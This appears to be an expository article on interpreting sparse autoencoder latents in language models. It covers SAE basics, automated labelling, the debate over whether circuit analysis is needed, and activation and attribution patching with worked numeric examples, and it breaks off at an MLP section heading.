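# The role of circuit analysis in interpreting sparse autoencoder features

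## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and how it is usually interpreted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and many latents seem to stand for something a person can name, such as a language, a food or a kind of legal clause. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

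Researchers usually name a latent after the texts on which it is most active. This takes little effort and the names often look sensible, but it does not show how the network computes the latent or how it then uses it. Circuit analysis traces both through the network's parts. It takes far more effort, and researchers disagree about how often a latent needs it before they can rely on the name.

### The parts of a transformer

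Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their design in the form interpretability researchers use. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

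A layer consists of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, one head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ settle which positions the head reads, and they come from a query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ that compares the vectors at the two positions. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these operations are separable. A head might look back to the previous mention of a name, for instance, and copy nothing of the name except a signal that there was one.

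The MLP block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the residual vector with an input direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds an output direction, scaled by that function's output, to the residual stream.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Every component only adds to the residual stream, so if we treat the model's normalisation steps as a fixed rescaling, the logits are a sum with one term per component. A component affects the output directly through its own term and indirectly by changing the input to later heads and neurons.

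### Why single neurons are hard to label

Early work tried to interpret individual neurons, which seem like the natural unit, but some neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's 2023 research summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

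The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small networks with synthetic data, where the experimenters knew exactly which properties of the input (its "features") the network had to represent. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, such networks could represent more features than they had dimensions. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with one another, so the network needs a nonlinearity to filter out the interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives two conditions that make superposition worthwhile: the features involved must rarely be active together, so that most potential collisions never happen, and the remaining errors must be small enough to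 do little harm later in the network. A neuron then looks polysemantic because many feature directions have some component along its coordinate axis.

It is less certain whether superposition causes polysemantic neurons in any given model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable units even without it. A latent that seems interpretable is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit.

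### From activations to latents

If each activity vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, we might find those directions by searching for a set that can rebuild each vector from only a few of its members. This is a known problem called sparse dictionary learning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took this approach. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large set of interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

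Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic equations. Let $z$ be a vector of $d$ activations at one token position, for example the residual stream after some layer. The encoder computes the activations of $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $d$:

$$h(z) = \sigma(z W_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{z} = h(z) W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

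Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Each latent $k$ has two vectors of its own. Its encoder direction $e_k$, a column of $W_{enc}$, sets when it fires: the latent is active if $z \cdot e_k$ plus a bias comes out above zero. Its decoder direction $d_k$, a row of $W_{dec}$, is what the latent writes into the reconstruction. Put together,

$$z = b_{dec} + \sum_k h_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

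where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reproduce.

Training minimizes the squared length of the error plus a constant times the sum of all latent activations. The second term is a penalty that drives most latents to zero on any given token. A larger constant leaves fewer latents active, which makes them easier to interpret but worsens the reconstruction. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input without separating it into features. Later designs enforce sparsity in the nonlinearity itself, for instance by keeping only the $K$ largest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studies SAEs with fewer than 60 latents active at a time, out of dictionaries that in one case held 131,000.

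The error term is large enough to matter. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. They also cite work that found much of the error can be predicted from the original vector. Some of what the SAE drops is therefore structured, so an explanation that mentions only latents may omit part of the computation.

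The language model runs without the SAE, whose latents are approximations fitted afterwards. What a latent "does" when it fires is shorthand for how the component $h_k d_k$ of the activity affects the rest of the network. The same terms are used for transcoders, which are sparse replacements for an MLP layer that approximate the layer's output from its input.

### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary of this size is too large to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 from examples of text, and most later work adapts their method to latents. Paulo and colleagues' version has three steps.

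They first ran the language model over 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent fired. They then gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating examples per latent, and it wrote a short description of each latent. Each example was a 32-token passage with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Another model then tried to predict the activations from the description. Depending on the method, it picked out the passages on which the latent fires (detection), judged whether the right tokens were marked in a passage (fuzzing), or estimated the activation of each token (simulation). Descriptions that led to more accurate predictions scored higher.

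The quality of a description depends heavily on which examples the explainer is given. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, which are most of the cases. Descriptions based on examples from across the activation range covered more, but some were too broad to be informative. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used four examples from each of ten bands of activation strength, spanning the whole range. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) combined the five strongest contexts with five random ones, because the strongest tend to be so alike that the explainer describes their shared wording instead of the latent's more general function.

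A common supplement looks at the decoder direction. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the latent's logit weights, one number for each vocabulary token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_k)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step. When the latent fires, it raises the logits of tokens with high values in $w$ and lowers those of tokens with low values. Computing $w$ takes a single matrix multiplication and no text. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, the explainer receives the ten most raised and ten most lowered tokens along with the contexts. It must also state its confidence, and it may answer that the latent is uninterpretable. However, logit weights cover only the latent's direct effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues note that they miss its effects through later layers, a limitation that matters most for latents early in the network.

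The scoring step has stayed close to the original. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, a judge model writes a description from the passages that activate the latent most strongly, then predicts which of a set of unmarked passages also activate it. The explaining step has changed more recently. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose competing descriptions and test them on prompts it writes, and they report better explanations than a single pass gives. These tests can reveal that a description is too narrow, but if the agent varies only the text and measures only the latent, they don't show how the model computes the latent's activation from the text.

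### Three questions under one label

The label "harmful requests" on a latent can describe the texts on which the latent fires. People also take it to mean that the latent fires because earlier layers detect harmfulness, and that raising the latent would make the model treat an innocent request as harmful. Activating examples are evidence only about when the latent fires, and even that evidence is incomplete.

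Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured one of these gaps. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79 per cent of a sample of the new texts that had failed to trigger the latent indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent for real examples themselves, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. The 6 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because Tian and colleagues had to discard most of the latents they sampled, including many that did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They acknowledge that this may favour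 simple latents.

What researchers learn about when a latent fires also depends on the texts they search. In the dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never fired in 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1 per cent never fired on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case from 2021 in which annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction in BERT, an older language model, depending on which data set the examples came from.

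Sharkey and colleagues state that activating examples show only what correlates with a latent, not what causes it to activate. The texts that activate a latent share many properties, and the network may compute the latent from any of them. People also bring their own concepts to the examples, and they can find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

There is direct evidence that labels can fail to describe a latent's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on activating examples with descriptions based on logit weights for 100 Gemma 2 latents. The two were similar for 41 latents. For 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the logit weights indicated a broader concept, and for 13 there was no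 clear relation. Every description in the sample had already passed a test on inputs and another on outputs, so bad labels alone don't explain the mismatches. One latent fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

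All three answers can differ for the same latent. Suppose a latent in a middle layer activates most strongly on surnames in court reports, such as "Alvarez" in an account of a fraud trial or "Okafor" in an appeal. The explainer describes it as "names of parties in legal proceedings", and the description scores well.

The latent actually fires on repeated surnames. A surname's embedding contributes to the latent's input, but not enough to make it fire. The rest comes from an attention head that attends to an earlier copy of the same token and adds a signal that one exists. Court reports top the list because they repeat surnames in nearly every sentence. The latent will also fire on repeated surnames in a novel or a football report, but not on the first mention of a defendant.

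Its effect is different again. The decoder direction raises the logits of "said", "told" and "replied", since a repeated name is often followed by a reporting verb. A later attention head may also use the direction to resolve the pronoun "he", an effect that the logit weights would not show. A detector for legal text built on this latent would wrongly flag sports articles, and amplifying the latent to get legal prose would produce dialogue instead.

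### What a circuit-level account contains

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation, consisting of the components and connections that produce a given behaviour or latent activation. Upstream components cause a latent to fire, and its firing changes the components downstream. Sharkey and colleagues divide a component's surroundings into input causes, intermediate causes, intermediate effects and output effects, and treat everything else as irrelevant.

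For the surname latent, the upstream half of the account would list the tokens that contribute and the components that carry their contribution. It would have to explain why the attention head reads the earlier mention and what the head copies from there. It would also explain how the contributions combine, because a list of important parts would not show that neither the surname nor the repetition signal is enough alone. The downstream half would list the later heads, neurons or latents that respond to the decoder direction, and the output tokens whose logits change as a result. A careful account would also include how much of the latent's input comes from reconstruction error, which no latent explains, and the kinds of prompt on which the circuit holds.

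Such an account makes predictions that the label does not. Removing the head's signal should stop the latent from activating on repeated surnames. Removing the latent should make "said" less likely after a name without changing the probability of legal vocabulary.

The SAE itself provides none of this. Sharkey and colleagues observe that an SAE decomposes activations, whereas the mechanisms lie in the weights and nonlinearities that act on those activations, so finding them takes further analysis. That analysis is also more expensive than describing latents, which Paulo and colleagues estimate costs 200 dollars for a million latents. A causal test typically needs a separate run of the language model for each component, which can be prohibitive when the components are latents. Gradient-based estimates take less compute but are sometimes poor approximations.

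## Three answers to whether circuits are needed

Some researchers think activating examples and output effects are enough to interpret most latents. Others consider a label incomplete until someone has worked out how the network computes the latent. Sceptics of both positions doubt that circuits made of latents can settle the question, because the model may not compute with latents.

### The case for examples and output effects

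Researchers more often imply that examples are enough, through how they define their task, than claim it explicitly. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an AI agent for explaining latents, defines an explanation as a description of the input patterns that cause a latent to activate. By that definition, a description that correctly predicts when the latent activates is complete, whatever happens inside the network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, treats circuit analysis as "a further step" beyond the study of individual latents.

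A large part of the case for labels is that they take less work than circuits. A label costs a small fraction of a cent, whereas a circuit requires a separate analysis for each latent and often for each prompt. Someone looking for the latents related to deception in a dictionary of 131,000 cannot trace them all, so they need labels to decide which ones to trace.

Prediction tests can also expose a bad label. The surname latent described earlier was labelled "Names of parties in legal proceedings", which would fail if the test texts included football reports. The natural remedy would be a wider range of examples, which doesn't require tracing an attention head. *SAGE* follows this approach with an agent that proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on the SAE and revises them. The agent can conclude that the latent responds to more than one pattern.

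To study how a latent affects the output, researchers can also look at its logit weights or use steering, which means raising or lowering the latent and seeing how the model's text changes. Unlike logit weights, steering measures the latent's total effect, and researchers don't need to know the path from the latent to the output.

For some purposes it is enough to know when a latent fires. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes a search for concepts that predict how many readers engage with a news headline. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, select latents that predict engagement, and label them from the headlines on which they fire. Each label is then a hypothesis about readers, to be tested on further data. A circuit would show how the network recognises, say, a headline phrased as a question, but the hypothesis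 doesn't depend on that.

Peng and colleagues don't argue that circuits are unnecessary in general. Their other main example of success is Anthropic's 2025 work on the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem, which relied on circuit tracing. They also report that researchers disagree about how to choose the examples for a label, and suggest that the choice should depend on what the label is for.

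### The case for tracing the computation

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) disputes the "implicit assumption" that the contexts in which a latent activates are enough to characterise what it does. Latents inherit whatever function the reconstructed activations have in the model, and a list of contexts does not show that function. The paper therefore calls example-based interpretation "correlational rather than mechanistic". It proposes interpreting latents from the weights of the SAE and the surrounding model, then testing those interpretations with interventions.

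Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object more specifically that the tokens marked for the explainer model may not be the ones that made the latent fire. One latent they examined activates on references to things the text has already mentioned. The later reference is marked, but the earlier mention, without which the latent would not have fired, is not. The explainer has to infer the connection, and may instead produce a description as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, make a similar criticism and extend it to logit weights, which they say neglect a component's influence on tokens further ahead.

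Golimblevskaia and colleagues also worry about the explainer, a large language model that nobody fully understands. Using it to explain another model replaces one black box with another, and its description can change with the prompt, the data set and the explainer's training. If researchers first find the tokens that contributed to an activation, the explainer has less to infer. They can also group a latent's examples by the components that produced each activation, which may separate two mechanisms that fire on similar-looking texts.

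Tracing can reveal triggers that researchers would not think to look for. In a small model, a latent that seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark turned out to fire on a Hindi character as well. Missed triggers matter most when people rely on a latent to predict unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model that screens job applications has a latent labelled "likely to perform well". Its activating examples might all be strong applications, but tracing might show that words indicating the applicant's sex contribute to it, which would be evidence of bias that is not apparent from the label.

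The same problem arises when researchers compare models. Two models may have latents with nearly identical activating examples but compute those latents by different mechanisms. The latents may then behave differently on unusual inputs, so researchers would have to compare the mechanisms to find out whether both models learned the same thing.

A good prediction score doesn't rule out these problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The gap between trained and random models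 was clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer.

The labels for the random models could still be accurate, because their latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, a pattern that is easy to describe. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but in random models they did not. Heap and colleagues note that even a random network performs a basic computation, since it may preserve or amplify the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that faithfully. Their result therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, even if the labels correctly describe when its latents fire.

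Supporters of tracing allow that some latents need it more than others. Golimblevskaia and colleagues distinguish latents that respond to particular tokens from those that depend on context. They can derive a description of a token-based latent from the weights and check it by running the tokens through the model. Weights alone can mislead when a latent depends on context, so researchers have to look at how it arises on actual inputs. If most latents in a dictionary are token-based, this position is compatible with the claim that examples suffice for most of them.

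### Whether latents are the right units

Tracing the computation assumes that latents are sensible things to trace. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions a strong version of this assumption, in which a feature is a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. This version implies that any mechanism in the model should break down usefully into such directions. If a mechanism doesn't, a circuit diagram made of latents could describe the latents accurately and still explain the model poorly.

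Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) distinguishes "features of the activations", which help describe the statistical structure of a layer's activity, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. SAEs trained on a single layer get no information about how later layers use its activity, so they are likely to find features of the activations.

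One of the post's examples involves red and blue squares and circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape as separate variables. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object, or it could learn the four combinations, such as "red square", with only one active for each object. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. The label "red square" would then be perfectly accurate on examples, even though the model's computation has no such unit.

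SAEs do not always learn combinations. If $k$ colours and $k$ shapes were present at once, a dictionary of combinations would need $k^2$ active latents, while a dictionary of separate properties would need only $2k$, which is sparser when $k \geq 3$. But the model might still be using the combinations, because they suit its later computations. The SAE would not show this, since the dictionary that describes the activity most sparsely need not be the one the model uses.

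*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* also describes an MLP layer with ten neurons that approximates $x^2$ for an input $x$. The layer's output weights combine the ten activations into a single number, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the rest of the network. An SAE trained on the activations would probably find several directions, but not that one.

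In a real layer, many such computations may overlap. The post gives a hypothetical example in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function. Latents fitted to this activity might fire on texts related to a particular function and so get sensible labels, while their connections to the next layer would look too complicated to follow. Tracing might then fail to correct bad labels, because a complicated circuit could mean either that the model's computation is complicated or that the SAE has divided it up in the wrong way.

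*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examined a related question in actual SAEs. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. Co-author Neel Nanda had also co-written a 2024 paper on interpreting latents through transcoder circuits, so the groups of researchers behind these positions overlap somewhat.

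Stitching tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activity. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed, and if it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. The experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations.

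To test whether latents were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

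These decompositions are partial. The meta-SAE accounted for about 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from other latents is missing. The method also compares directions without examining what later layers do with them, so the model could still use "Einstein" as a single unit. The results do undermine the idea that one dictionary size gives the correct list of units. A circuit drawn with 768 latents will have different nodes from one drawn with 98,304, and the SAE itself gives no reason to prefer either. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest that researchers either look for them by other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

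### Replies to the sceptics

Several commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* accepted its examples but disagreed with its pessimistic title. One suggested changing a latent while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. If the output doesn't change that way, the latent probably reflects a pattern in the data that the model doesn't use. The Apollo researchers agreed that this test gives some evidence, but a direction close to one the model uses would also pass it.

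Another commenter thought that an imperfect division did little harm. A researcher who has latents for "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects on later layers to recover the effect of "red". The commenter argued that interpreters always have to translate, because the model does not represent things in human concepts, and that an SAE is valuable mostly because it provides units people can understand. The Apollo researchers answered that the same argument applies to individual neurons, which represent the activity with no reconstruction error. In their view, a decomposition fails at its main purpose if people have to study later computations to put its units together correctly.

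The researchers conceded that they had no conclusive argument. They recommended methods that use more information about the model, such as training on several layers at once or decomposing the weights directly. Transcoders partly do this, but the researchers agreed with a commenter that ordinary transcoders could still learn a single "red square" feature instead of separate features for "red" and "square".

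### Where the views part

Everyone can accept that activating examples sometimes hide the cause of an activation, so the disagreement is partly about how often this happens. If tracing changes the label of one latent in a hundred, examples are good enough for most purposes, and researchers can save tracing for latents that something important depends on. If it changes the labels of most context-dependent latents, labels based on examples alone are unreliable for many of the more abstract concepts that people care about. A handful of case studies is enough to show that such errors happen but not to estimate how common they are.

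It is also unclear whether anyone can read a circuit without the labels that tracing is supposed to improve, since someone has to say what its nodes stand for. Arora and colleagues observe that earlier work on circuit tracing relied on people interpreting nodes by inspecting data such as their activating examples. An error in the resulting labels would carry over into the account of the circuit. Their method instead describes nodes by the input tokens that contribute to them and the output tokens they affect. It still passes texts with highlighted tokens to an explainer model, much as example-based methods do, but the highlights mark causes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses neither a collection of texts nor a language model. However, one commenter on the Apollo post argued that weights alone can show that a classifier separates A from B, but not what A and B are.

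A circuit helps only if it is small enough to understand and matches what the model does. A latent that depends slightly on hundreds of earlier latents technically has a circuit, but listing those latents would explain little. *Query Circuits* (2025) cautions that circuits may omit important computations and that latents may be unfaithful or respond to several unrelated things. David Udell tried to explain GPT-2 small's predictions with circuits of SAE latents and concluded that approximations made separately at each layer cannot be combined into a full explanation. He expects better results from transcoders that span several layers. Arora and colleagues trace MLP neurons instead of latents. If latents make poor nodes, the problem may be SAEs rather than circuit analysis.

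Even an accurate circuit may not be worth the effort if it doesn't improve the description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* calls the automatic description of arbitrary circuits an open challenge, so people still do much of the work. The usual scores may also understate the benefit. A description of the surname latent that included the attention head and the earlier mention would predict activations no better than "repeated surnames", so it would score no higher on a test of prediction. The extra detail would help only someone who wanted to know what happens when the head fails or when a new kind of text triggers it.

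## Tracing a latent back through earlier layers

To find out what makes a latent fire, researchers can change something earlier in the network and check whether the latent still fires. Activation patching does this by replacing an internal activation with its value from another run of the model. Its other names include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Most studies measure how the patch changes the model's output, such as the gap between the logits of two candidate words. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that a circuit can also end at an activation in the middle of the model, which researchers then measure instead. To trace a latent, they measure the latent's activation.

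Suppose the surname latent fires on the last word of "Alvarez denied the charge, and the judge asked Alvarez" but not on the last word of "Okafor denied the charge, and the judge asked Alvarez". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. She then reruns the first prompt, replacing one attention head's output at the last position with its stored value from the second prompt, and lets the rest of the network run from there. If the latent no longer fires, its firing depended on that head's output. She repeats this for every head and MLP.

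Let $a$ be the component's activation in the original run and $a'$ the value that replaces it. The effect of the patch on latent $k$ is

$$\Delta h_k = h_k(a') - h_k(a)$$

where everything after the component is free to respond to the change.

The researcher could also copy activations in the other direction, from the first prompt into the second. Nanda explains that this finds activations that are sufficient, whereas the procedure above finds those that are necessary. The two methods can give different results. If a latent fires when either A or B is present, removing A alone has no effect, but restoring A to a run that lacks both makes the latent fire. If the latent fires only when both are present, removing either one stops it from firing, but restoring just one to a run that lacks both has no effect.

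### Estimating every patch at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from gradients. If $a'$ is close to $a$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

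$$h_k(a') \approx h_k(a) + (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a}$$

Subtracting $h_k(a)$ from both sides leaves the estimate:

$$\Delta h_k \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a}$$

The formula subtracts the clean value from the patched value and multiplies the result by the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the latent's activation changes as $a$ changes, measured at the original run. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds this rate for every activation in the network in one backward pass from the latent. Two forward passes supply the values of $a$ and $a'$, so three passes are enough for every component.

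Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every attention head separately in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and look inside only the ones that matter. Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* extended the method from components to the connections between them, still using three passes.

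The saving is smaller than these figures suggest for tracing many latents, because each target latent needs its own backward pass, although all of them can share the forward passes. The saving also shrinks if the candidate causes are SAE latents, because there are fewer to patch: a latent that is inactive in both runs cannot have an effect. Kramár and colleagues note that some successful early SAEs had only 10 to 20 latents active per token for a layer of 500 neurons. Patching every active latent one by one therefore remains practical in larger models than patching every neuron does.

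Nanda recommends attribution patching for exploration. Researchers can use it to rank the components, then test the highest-ranked ones with activation patching. They may never test an important component if attribution patching wrongly gives it a low score. Wrongly high scores are less of a problem because each adds only one extra run.

### The choice of baseline

The score also depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the component's activation. It can be zero, the component's mean over a data set, or its value on a contrasting prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus in the literature on such choices.

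In the example, the last word is "Alvarez" in both prompts, so its embedding is the same in both runs, the difference $a' - a$ is zero, and the embedding's score is zero. The head's output differs, so the method attributes the whole effect to the head. This helps explain how the network detects the repetition, but it doesn't show that the latent ignores whether the word is a surname. Testing that requires another pair of prompts, in which the repeated word is a surname in one and an ordinary noun in the other. Nanda regards isolating the differences between prompts as the purpose of patching, since closely matched prompts cancel out the many computations they share.

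A zero baseline attributes the latent's activation to both the surname and the repetition. However, setting a head's output to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs on real text, so the latent may stop activating for reasons unrelated to what the head normally does. A mean baseline is less extreme but depends on the data set. In a collection of court reports, where surnames repeat constantly, the average repetition signal would be high, so replacing the signal with its average would make it look less important than it is.

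To write a contrasting prompt, a researcher must already suspect what the latent responds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that for many interesting behaviours nobody has a hypothesis to build pairs from. They repeated their circuit experiments with a zero baseline and report that their findings held. Zero is also a more natural baseline for an upstream latent than for a head or a neuron, because most latents are at zero on any given token.

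### A latent near its threshold

A latent's activation changes abruptly in slope at the point where it starts to fire, which is a problem for a method that assumes a constant slope. Suppose the surname latent computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + 0.5\,a_2 - 2.2)$$

where $a_1$ is the strength of the repetition signal and $a_2$ that of the surname's own embedding. On some prompt $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, so the latent fires at 0.3. If we set $a_1$ to zero, the sum inside the ReLU falls to $-1.7$ and the latent goes silent, a change of $-0.3$. The slope with respect to $a_1$ is 1 while the latent is active, so attribution patching estimates the change as $(0 - 2) \times 1 = -2$. An activation of 0.3 cannot fall by 2. The estimate is wrong because it continues the slope past the point where the latent has stopped firing.

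Attribution patching can also underestimate an effect when the latent starts out inactive. If $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0$, the sum is $-0.2$, so the slope is zero. Attribution patching then estimates that raising $a_2$ to 1 has no effect, but the change actually makes the latent fire at 0.3. Nanda considers overestimates less of a problem because a follow-up test can correct them.

Even the exact effects are awkward to interpret. Setting $a_2$ to zero in the original example leaves $2 - 2.2 = -0.2$, so the latent's activation again drops to zero, a change of $-0.3$. Setting both inputs to zero also changes the activation by $-0.3$. The separate effects sum to $-0.6$, twice the effect of removing both inputs, because removing either one is enough to deactivate the latent.

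Integrated gradients corrects the slope problem by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the original value to the baseline:

$$\Delta h = (a' - a) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a + s(a' - a)} ds$$

As $a_1$ falls from 2 to 0, the latent stays active until $a_1$ reaches 1.7, which is 15 per cent of the way, so the average slope is 0.15. This gives $-2 \times 0.15 = -0.3$, the correct answer. In practice, researchers sample the path at a few points. With ten points at $0.2, 0.4, \ldots, 2$, only two lie above 1.7, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimate is $-0.4$.

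For a single input, the exact integral equals the difference between the two end values, which activation patching obtains with one run. Integrated gradients saves computation only if many inputs move along their paths in the same runs. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ shrink to zero together, the latent reaches zero 12 per cent of the way along the path. Integrated gradients then assigns them changes of $-0.24$ and $-0.06$, which add up to the correct total but no longer show that removing either input alone would reduce the latent to zero.

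| Inputs set to zero | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in activation | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Attribution patching | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, one input at a time | −0.3 | −0.3 | |
| Integrated gradients, both inputs together | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.3 |
| Actual change in pre-activation | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Researchers often avoid the threshold by tracing the latent's pre-activation, the value inside the ReLU. In this example the pre-activation is a weighted sum, so attribution patching is exact for it and the separate effects add up to the total effect. The repetition signal contributes four times as much to the pre-activation as the surname does. The scores are also useful when the latent is inactive, because they show which inputs raised the pre-activation and which lowered it.

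A pre-activation score alone does not show that a component affected whether the latent fired. A component that raises the pre-activation from $-5$ to $-4$ scores 1 but changes nothing downstream. Estimating the pre-activation without the component and then applying the ReLU fixes this. For example, removing $a_1$ lowers the pre-activation from 0.3 to $-1.7$, so the activation falls from 0.3 to 0. This method doesn't work for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations, because whether a latent fires then also depends on the other latents' activations.

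### Going back through an MLP

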